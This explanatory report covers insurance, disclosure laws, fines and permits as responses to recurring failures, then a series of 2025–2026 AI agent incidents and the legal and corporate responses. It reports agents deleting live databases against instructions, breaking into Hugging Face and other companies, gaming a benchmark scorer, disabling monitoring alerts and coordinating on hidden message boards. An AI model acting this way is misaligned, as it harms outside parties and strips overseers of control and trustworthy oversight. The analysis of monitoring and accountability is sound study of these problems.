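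The maximum loss is a problem because so many companies use the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim this year. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect about ten and will very rarely see more than 20. Now suppose all 1,000 customers depend on one model, and there is a 1% chance of a defect that leads them all to claim. The average is still ten claims, but the insurer needs enough money to pay 1,000. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that this dependence on a few models was the clearest new problem for insurers. The comparison used insurers' public statements about their cover, which may differ from what they would pay.

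Insurers could not set conditions for AI cover simply by reusing those from cyber insurance. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them. Requiring a second proof of identity, for example, can stop a stranger from logging in but can't stop an authorized chatbot from inventing a legal citation. Kenneally's company sells risk evidence to insurers, so she has an interest in this conclusion, though the result is unsurprising.

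### Who bears an excluded loss?

An exclusion could undo some of the moral hazard. In the original example, the firm would again face the full $50 million loss, so it would buy the control. Companies that used AI carelessly because their general liability policy would cover any mistake now have a reason to check the AI's work or use it for fewer tasks.

A loss encourages prevention only if it falls on someone who can prevent it. Many AI failures begin in a model that the company using it didn't build and can't inspect. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. Under such terms, a company that pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses $5 million because of a fault in it could recover at most 4% of its loss from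 the developer. Whether or not that company has insurance, the developer has the same weak incentive to fix the model. A large customer might demand better terms, but it has few suppliers to choose from.

Developers already bear most of the losses for which courts hold them responsible, either directly or through captives, because insurers won't sell them enough cover. Exclusions in standard policies therefore change little for them, and legal liability matters more. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, argues that insurance without liability probably won't make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Without liability, removing insurance probably won't either, because an exclusion can't return a loss to a developer if nobody can make the developer pay for it.

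Victims would bear some of the losses. A small company with an excluded claim may go bankrupt before it has paid the people it harmed. Removing insurance then takes away the victims' compensation without making the company much more careful, because the company could never have paid in full. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a disaster exceeding a company's assets and insurance leaves the company with no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

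Governments may step in, as the UK did for Jaguar, which reportedly had no cyber insurance when attackers stopped its factories. Facing the whole loss evidently did not guarantee that Jaguar's defenses would hold. CSIS wants the US government to prepare a backstop for catastrophic AI losses, like the one for terrorism. This would keep insurers in the market but move part of the cost to taxpayers, so it would need safety conditions. CSIS also proposes that governments license independent organizations to verify how companies manage AI risks.

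The exclusions probably leave more losses with companies that use AI, and with people harmed by it, than with the developers who could fix the models. People outside any contract are in the weakest position. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI under which to make a claim. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and for $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when CSIS published its account.

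## How regulators and courts respond

When no contract makes a company pay for harm to outsiders, as with the Hugging Face break-in, the law can shift the loss back to the company that could have prevented it. Governments usually try to do this by making companies disclose their failures, pay for them or fix the cause. A few regulators can also withdraw a company's permission to operate.

### Disclosure laws

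California passed the first US breach notification law in 2002. Since July 2003, businesses have had to tell California residents when an unauthorized person obtains certain unencrypted data about them, such as a name with a Social Security number. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that it had sold their records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. It had no legal duty to tell anyone else, but after a public outcry it notified about 110,000 people in other states. Those states began to copy California, and by 2018 all 50 had a notification law. Since January 2026, California has also required businesses to send most notices within 30 days.

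Disclosing a data breach can reduce harm in two ways. People who receive a notice can freeze their credit or watch their accounts. The company has to pay for the letters and deal with angry customers, reporters and lawyers, which gives it a reason to prevent the next breach. Only the second effect addresses the cause of breaches. The first can even make breaches easier for a company to tolerate, because the victims protect themselves.

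*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated the laws' overall effect using reports that consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft in states that had a law with changes in states that didn't yet have one. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

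An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect, so the estimate may not be very stable. It could also be too low, because a breach notice may prompt victims to report a theft they would not otherwise have reported. National companies also often notified customers everywhere once a few states required it, which would have helped people in the comparison states too. The study can't show whether companies became more careful or only their customers did, and most identity theft continued.

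In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted a rule requiring public companies to announce a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would want to know about it. In the two years after the SEC clarified the rule in 2024, 29 companies reported a material incident and 50 used a voluntary form for other incidents, according to a law firm's count cited in American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*.

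By comparison, the Identity Theft Resource Center counted 3,322 data compromises in 2025. Many happened at private companies, schools and hospitals, which the SEC's disclosure rule doesn't cover. The rule's materiality test also filters out breaches that mostly harm outsiders, so the duty to disclose weakens as a company shifts more of the harm to others. If a company loses its customers' data and its own value barely changes, it may reasonably decide that investors don't need to know.

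Five banking and securities trade groups want the SEC to repeal the rule. They argue that confidential reports to bank regulators are enough, and that a public filing tells attackers which companies are vulnerable. A lawyer whose firm supports repeal told American Banker that criminals had cited the rule when negotiating ransoms. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replied that companies don't have to reveal how the attackers got in, and that without the rule investors couldn't judge how well a company manages cyber risk. The ransom argument is the more persuasive part of the banks' case, since it holds even if filings leave out technical details. Dalton is right that investors can't respond to incidents they don't hear about, although their small reactions so far suggest that disclosure puts little pressure on most companies. The rule was still in force in mid-2026, but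 the SEC's chair had opened a broad review of disclosure requirements.

Congress passed a third kind of reporting law in 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), so that the government would learn about attacks on services such as power and transport. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns about the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, when the government still relied on voluntary reports. Covered companies will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

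For now, only civilian federal agencies must report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency missed an October 2025 deadline to finalize a rule that would require others to report, and in November 2026 the rule was still awaiting White House approval, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this kind of reporting could have begun 20 years earlier if officials hadn't expected insurers and other private companies to collect the data.

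### T-Mobile's breaches

T-Mobile US, one of the country's three largest mobile networks, had at least one breach in every year from 2018 to 2023.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Attackers took account details of about 2 million customers |
| 2019 | Attackers reached the data of more than 1 million prepaid customers |
| 2020 | Attackers got into staff email accounts and, in a separate breach, the call-related records of about 200,000 customers |
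| 2021 | An attacker stole data on 76.6 million people, including many Social Security numbers |
| 2022 | An attacker reached a platform that T-Mobile provides to companies reselling its service |
| 2023 | T-Mobile discovered that someone had taken data from 37 million accounts through a badly configured interface, and attackers also used stolen staff logins to view customer data in a sales application |

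In 2022, T-Mobile agreed to pay $350 million to settle customers' lawsuits over the 2021 breach, and to spend an extra $150 million on security by the end of 2023. In September 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, settled its investigations of the breaches from 2021 to 2023. T-Mobile paid a $15.75 million penalty and promised to spend the same amount on security. Separately, the US committee that reviews foreign investments fined T-Mobile $60 million for failing to prevent and report other unauthorized access to sensitive data after its merger with Sprint.

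The lawsuit settlement and the two penalties total about $426 million, or 0.13% of T-Mobile's revenue of about $320 billion from 2021 to 2024. The FCC penalty equaled less than two hours of T-Mobile's 2024 revenue, which was $81.4 billion, or $9.3 million an hour.

The FCC's orders probably mattered more than its penalty. T-Mobile's head of security had to report regularly to the board. The company had to adopt login methods that resist phishing and divide its network into zones, so that an attacker who broke into one could not easily reach the rest. It also had to keep less customer data and pay for independent security assessments. The FCC expected these changes to cost about ten times as much as the penalty.

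The attackers had used several methods, so patching each breach separately would not have dealt with the weaknesses the breaches shared. Dividing a network limits the damage from both a stolen password and a faulty interface. The FCC's order therefore resembles the response of the airline that looked for a common cause after two unrelated accidents, except that T-Mobile needed a regulator to demand that response.

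T-Mobile has shown signs of improvement. In late 2024 it said that hackers had come in through another company's network, but that its defenses had stopped them before they could reach customers' calls, texts or other sensitive data. The hackers may have belonged to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into several other US phone companies. This is T-Mobile's own account, and the company had started spending more on security before the FCC acted, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that the order worked.

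The public evidence doesn't establish why T-Mobile's breaches kept recurring. In January 2025, Washington State's attorney general sued the company over the 2021 breach, alleging that it had known about some of its security weaknesses for years. If internal records confirm this and show that managers refused to pay for repairs, cost shifting would be the best explanation. Drift would be the best explanation if the records instead show a series of temporary exceptions that nobody closed.

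### When a fine works as a price

A company that can pay a fine and carry on may treat the fine as the price of failing. That can be acceptable if the fine is set at the right level. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of a breach that would do $500 million of harm to other people. A repair costing $15 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $25 million of harm a year, so the company ought to make it.

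Now suppose the fine for a breach is $100 million, and the company has a 50% chance of escaping it. The repair would save the company only 5% × 50% × $100 million, or $2.5 million a year. It would do better to skip the repair and pay any fines. The fine would have to reach $600 million before the repair paid for itself. To make the company face the full harm, the regulator would need to set it by this formula:

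fine = harm ÷ probability of having to pay it

Here that is $500 million ÷ 0.5, or $1 billion.

If the repair cost $30 million a year instead, it would cost more than the harm it prevented. A company facing the correct fine would then be right to skip the repair and pay for the occasional breach, which would be a form of deliberate tolerance. Fines work this way only if the regulator can measure the harm, the company can afford the fine, and money can make up for the damage. They work better when victims receive the money.

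T-Mobile's settlement of the lawsuit over its 2021 breach came to $4.57 for each person affected. If the average victim spent half an hour dealing with the breach and valued that time at $20 an hour, the lost time alone would be worth $766 million, more than twice the settlement. The half hour is a guess, and many people probably did nothing, but the settlement also had to cover any fraud, so it was unlikely to compensate victims fully.

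A small fine can even make behavior worse. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini describe an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centers, six of which began to fine parents for picking up their children late. Late pickups at those centers roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty about something they could now pay for. Guilt may influence companies less, so the result may not carry over. But a modest settlement can similarly let a board regard the matter as closed.

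Delay also weakens a fine. The FCC's penalty came three years after the 2021 breach, and the managers who set the security budget may have changed jobs by then.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Driverless-car companies need a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate, so the DMV can restrict them without estimating harm or waiting years to collect a fine. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety." Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

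The California DMV's restriction on Waymo's freeway driving covers testing as well as commercial service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been offering freeway rides in five of its operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

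The ban gives Waymo a strong incentive to fix the cause, since the company loses freeway business every day until it does. It also puts the burden of proof on Waymo, which has to satisfy the DMV that its cars are safe on freeways. The engineers who wanted to delay Challenger's launch had to prove instead that launching was unsafe.

A ban can do more harm than good if people switch to something more dangerous. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that held for freeways, keeping Waymo off them could cause injuries. But an average over all driving is weak evidence of how the cars behave at freeway speed near construction workers, and the failures there were repeated and could obviously have killed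 someone. The DMV also targeted the problem fairly well, since it left Waymo on city streets, where most of its safety record comes from.

Losing a permit can matter far more than a fine. In October 2023, the California DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the DMV accused the company of misrepresenting what had happened. Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in state and federal penalties, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business. Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

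Few regulators could suspend or revoke the permits of a company like T-Mobile. The FCC licenses its radio frequencies, but revoking those licenses would cut off more than 100 million customers, so the threat isn't credible. A permit works best when the regulator can suspend one dangerous activity and leave the rest running. An AI regulator might, for example, stop a developer from running agents in cybersecurity tests without making it withdraw its chatbot. Neither California's nor New York's law on advanced AI requires a developer to hold a permit for such tests.

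### What AI companies must report

State laws in California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of "frontier" models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines frontier models as those that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act instead covers providers of "high-risk" systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit or medical care. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main rules for these systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before then.

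| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Trigger | Certain incidents causing death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same as SB 53 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
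| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The national market surveillance authority |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Left largely to each country |

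The EU's AI Act doesn't set a specific fine for failing to report under Article 73, but a provider that lacks proper reporting procedures could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a large company, 3% of revenue would be much more than the US limits. SB 53's $1 million limit applies to violations of that law's own duties, such as failing to report, although Schwarcz and Wolff describe it as applying to major incidents. It does not limit what victims can claim under other laws.

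Many serious but non-fatal incidents fall below the US thresholds. For example, SB 53 treats the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies if a developer loses control of a model, so a developer could lose control of its agents many times without having to report it, as long as nobody got hurt.

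SB 53 also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The attack on Marks & Spencer cost the retailer an estimated £300 million in operating profit, or about $400 million. Even if a frontier model had carried it out alone, the loss would have been less than half the $1 billion threshold, and lost profit might not count as property damage.

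The deception trigger is the only one that clearly covers near misses. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Whether this would qualify depends on if the agents deceived the company and how much danger their behavior revealed. The developer is the first to judge both questions, and a report would bring it unwelcome attention.

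New York's legislature originally planned to include more near misses. The bill it passed in June 2025 covered a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of a developer's controls, whether or not anyone was injured, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Legislators later replaced much of the bill with wording close to California's.

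Article 73 covers some non-fatal failures that the US laws leave out. If a hiring system illegally rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, the provider would have to report it even though nobody was physically hurt. But if a general-purpose agent deleted a small company's files, Article 73 usually wouldn't cover the incident, because the agent wouldn't be a high-risk system. Another part of the AI Act, Article 55, already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

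Schwarcz and Wolff support SB 53's emphasis on reporting because the reports could help governments and insurers learn which safeguards work. That is a good reason to collect them, but a law that mainly requires reports of deaths, injuries and catastrophes will produce very few. SB 53 also keeps individual reports out of public records, and the state will publish only anonymized summaries. This may make developers more candid, but it prevents customers and investors from responding to a particular company's failures.

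### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His office had opened a formal investigation by September and then served a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The suit came less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, while the FCC took much longer to penalize T-Mobile.

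Bonta makes two main claims, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. States have used nuisance law against polluters and, with mixed success, against makers of lead paint and opioids.

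OpenAI told investigators that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, according to the complaint, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public. If the figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents at most. OpenAI may have had good reasons to leave some out, for example if they were trivial, but outsiders couldn't have checked.

Bonta also argues, in the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If that is true, OpenAI could have prevented the attack but left others to bear the risk.

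OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. OpenAI also said the incident had not affected customer data. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five datasets belonging to its customers.

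OpenAI has a point about fairness, since other developers' agents also broke out of tests, but a common practice can still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt a precaution. That was a negligence case about lost cargo, so it doesn't decide this one, but by the same reasoning an industry couldn't excuse a dangerous habit on the grounds that everyone shares it.

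California has asked a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But a court might count misleading statements instead. In a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted hundreds of thousands of communications as violations, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million.

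A court order to change how OpenAI tests its agents could achieve more than the penalty, as the FCC's order probably did at T-Mobile. AI companies don't need a permit to operate, and such an order would be the closest thing to a conditional one. But a contested nuisance case can be very slow. Santa Clara County began California's lead paint case in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. OpenAI's models will be very different long before a case of that length ends.

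### Suits over harm to users

OpenAI also faces suits from at least eight other states, which say ChatGPT has hurt children, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Florida filed one of the earliest, in June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The suit seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

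The suits over harm to users involve the kinds of victims courts are used to compensating, such as injured people and bereaved families. Causation is hard to prove in these suits, because a person who dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot may have had many other troubles. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI accepts that its agents carried out the break-in, but the known damage was limited, and California is mainly concerned about what similar agents might do next. If judges insist on proof of serious injury, the state will find it hard to win a large remedy for a failure that exposed a danger before anyone was hurt.

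The two kinds of suit would also change different parts of the business. If Florida wins, OpenAI might have to redesign ChatGPT for vulnerable users, but it could leave its testing of agents unchanged. California's suit directly targets that testing. Unlike California, Florida has also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. T-Mobile's settlements and penalties all fell on the company, but a judgment against Altman would make him pay part of the cost, and he has the most power to change how OpenAI works.

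## AI incidents in 2025 and 2026, and the response to them

California's suit over OpenAI's testing followed more than a year of incidents in which AI agents deleted data or broke into computer systems without anyone telling them to. The incidents fit part of the definition of a chronic non-fatal failure, because they recurred, nobody is known to have died in them, and somebody could usually repair or pay for the damage. The definition also requires that organizations go on working in much the same way, and it is less clear whether AI companies have done so.

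### Deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent reported that the deletion was permanent, but Lemkin was able to restore the records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and began separating customers' live databases from the ones the agent works on.

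Replit changed its design quickly, but the change protected only Replit's customers. In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in a similar way. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. The newest separate copy was three months old, so customers arrived at rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. The hosting company later recovered the data. A failure can therefore keep recurring across an industry even if each company fixes its own product.

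Between these two incidents, in December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argued that companies were trusting the unreliable output of AI models because nothing terrible had happened yet, and were mistaking a lack of successful attacks for good security. He wrote this before the large incidents of 2026, so hindsight about them can't have influenced him.

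### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Agents running on these models were mostly supposed to work alone, and often without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents began leaving one another messages on an internal software service on May 12 and reached the internet on May 26.

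In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity problems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck began to pool their work, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, to investigate that week. They counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 that joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make it accept those answers. OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had reached its answer, so the attack didn't help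 them.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test material into a public dataset and took over an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, calls the immediate consequences limited but notes that similar behavior in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

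### Incidents at other companies

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a configuration mistake gave them internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their environment was real, but did not try to hide what they did.

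Meta and Google then confirmed similar cases (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion.

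In September, outside researchers reported that AI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own.

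Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done things outside evaluators would consider problematic. For example, OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Reuters reported that by early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents (*OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, 2026).

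### More incidents or more looking?

Many of the AI agent incidents in the news in September 2026 were old, but a reader following the coverage would have thought that agents were rapidly getting worse.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to a teacher's chemistry wiki | May to July | By September 9 |
| Attempted hacks of Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | By October 10 |
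| Intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics site | June 18 | September 24 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 16, and OpenAI's role on July 21 |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July 18 | By October 10 |

All five had happened or begun before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in. That announcement led people to search, and they found the others. The Australian intrusion took 98 days to become public. Fortune (2026) described how independent researchers traced agents' activity through public logs and old text-sharing sites. The evidence about who was responsible varies in strength. Transluce, the research lab that found the Canadian attempts, would not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

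The number of episodes that a company finds depends on three things:

episodes found = test runs × share of runs with misbehavior × share of misbehavior detected

Suppose a company's agents misbehave in 2% of 500,000 runs, or 10,000 times. If its monitors catch 5% of these episodes, it will find 500. If it improves the monitors to catch 80%, it will find 8,000, although the agents are behaving as before. Even if it also halved the rate of misbehavior, it would find 4,000, eight times as many as at first. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records in October, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), so its total of known incidents could keep rising for months even if its agents never misbehaved again.

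The tens of thousands of episodes also vary widely in seriousness. Mills reports that some came from tests designed to provoke misbehavior, some were failed attempts, and most caused no known harm. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but escaping was the only way to complete the task in those runs.

OpenAI's training records provide better evidence of a real increase. After the break-in, the company ran its monitors over the records of a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in. As training went on, agents probed the limits of their environment more often and sent more unauthorized messages. Better monitoring can't explain that increase, because OpenAI examined the whole run afterwards. But a rise during one model's training doesn't show that incidents became more common across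 the industry.

To learn whether incidents are increasing, AI companies could run the same monitor on a random sample of test runs every month and publish the incident rate. A company that only counts the incidents it happens to find will look worse the harder it searches, which discourages searching.

### Warnings that changed little

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

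On July 4 the agents caused so much traffic that the internal software service crashed. Security staff closed one route the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Testing then resumed, and by July 8 the agents had set up a new board.

The leaders handling the July crash didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although colleagues had seen it weeks earlier. This looks very much like what Vaughan called structural secrecy. The repair also resembles NASA's response to the foam strikes, when staff fixed the damage but not its cause.

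Escapes were apparently familiar inside OpenAI. An unnamed employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that the company always tried to patch the holes afterwards. One employee's remark is weak evidence of a habit, but the events of early July are consistent with it.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed executives months before the break-in, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the newspaper's account of the reply, which was that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and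 acts promptly on reported problems.

This warning identified the right weakness, although executives at a large company receive many warnings and reporters rarely write about the ones that come to nothing. OpenAI admits in its postmortem that its main monitoring system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, wasn't running on the tests that led to the break-in. The company calculates that the system as it stood in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

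If the newspaper's account of the emails is right, executives heard about the danger and put the schedule first, so unnoticed drift doesn't explain their decision. Deliberate tolerance explains it only if they also decided how much failure they would accept. Cost shifting fits better, because much of the harm from an escaped agent falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face. But the executives may have thought the danger was small.

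In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says that an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

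Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages. If the researchers leaked secrets that METR had no need to see, firing them is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats warnings. If they told METR what it needed to know, the company punished people for making independent oversight work. Either way, colleagues may hesitate to pass on bad news, and the three researchers said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

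METR has also criticized Anthropic. In October, it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version led METR to think that monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. In November, it added that another Anthropic report, from August, had understated how much the company's progress was speeding up.

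This reassurance is worrying because it stops holding as the models improve. But Anthropic gave METR the access it needed to write such a critical review, which a company determined to hide its problems would be unlikely to do.

### Pauses and postmortems

In response to the break-in, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's partial halt to work on a model called Astra as perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model's development specifically because of its hacking ability.

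On September 26, the day after disclosing that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Two days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). In the spring, by contrast, executives had put the release schedule ahead of staff concerns, according to The New York Times.

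OpenAI stopped its most valuable work in response to these incidents, which it wouldn't have done if it had treated them as routine. Its leaders were clearly under pressure from reporters, governments and their own staff to fix the cause by September.

OpenAI decided when each pause began, and it alone decides when it has done enough to resume. It had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of November, so the delay was short. A short delay is enough if OpenAI fixed the problem, but outsiders can't tell whether it did from the length of the delay.

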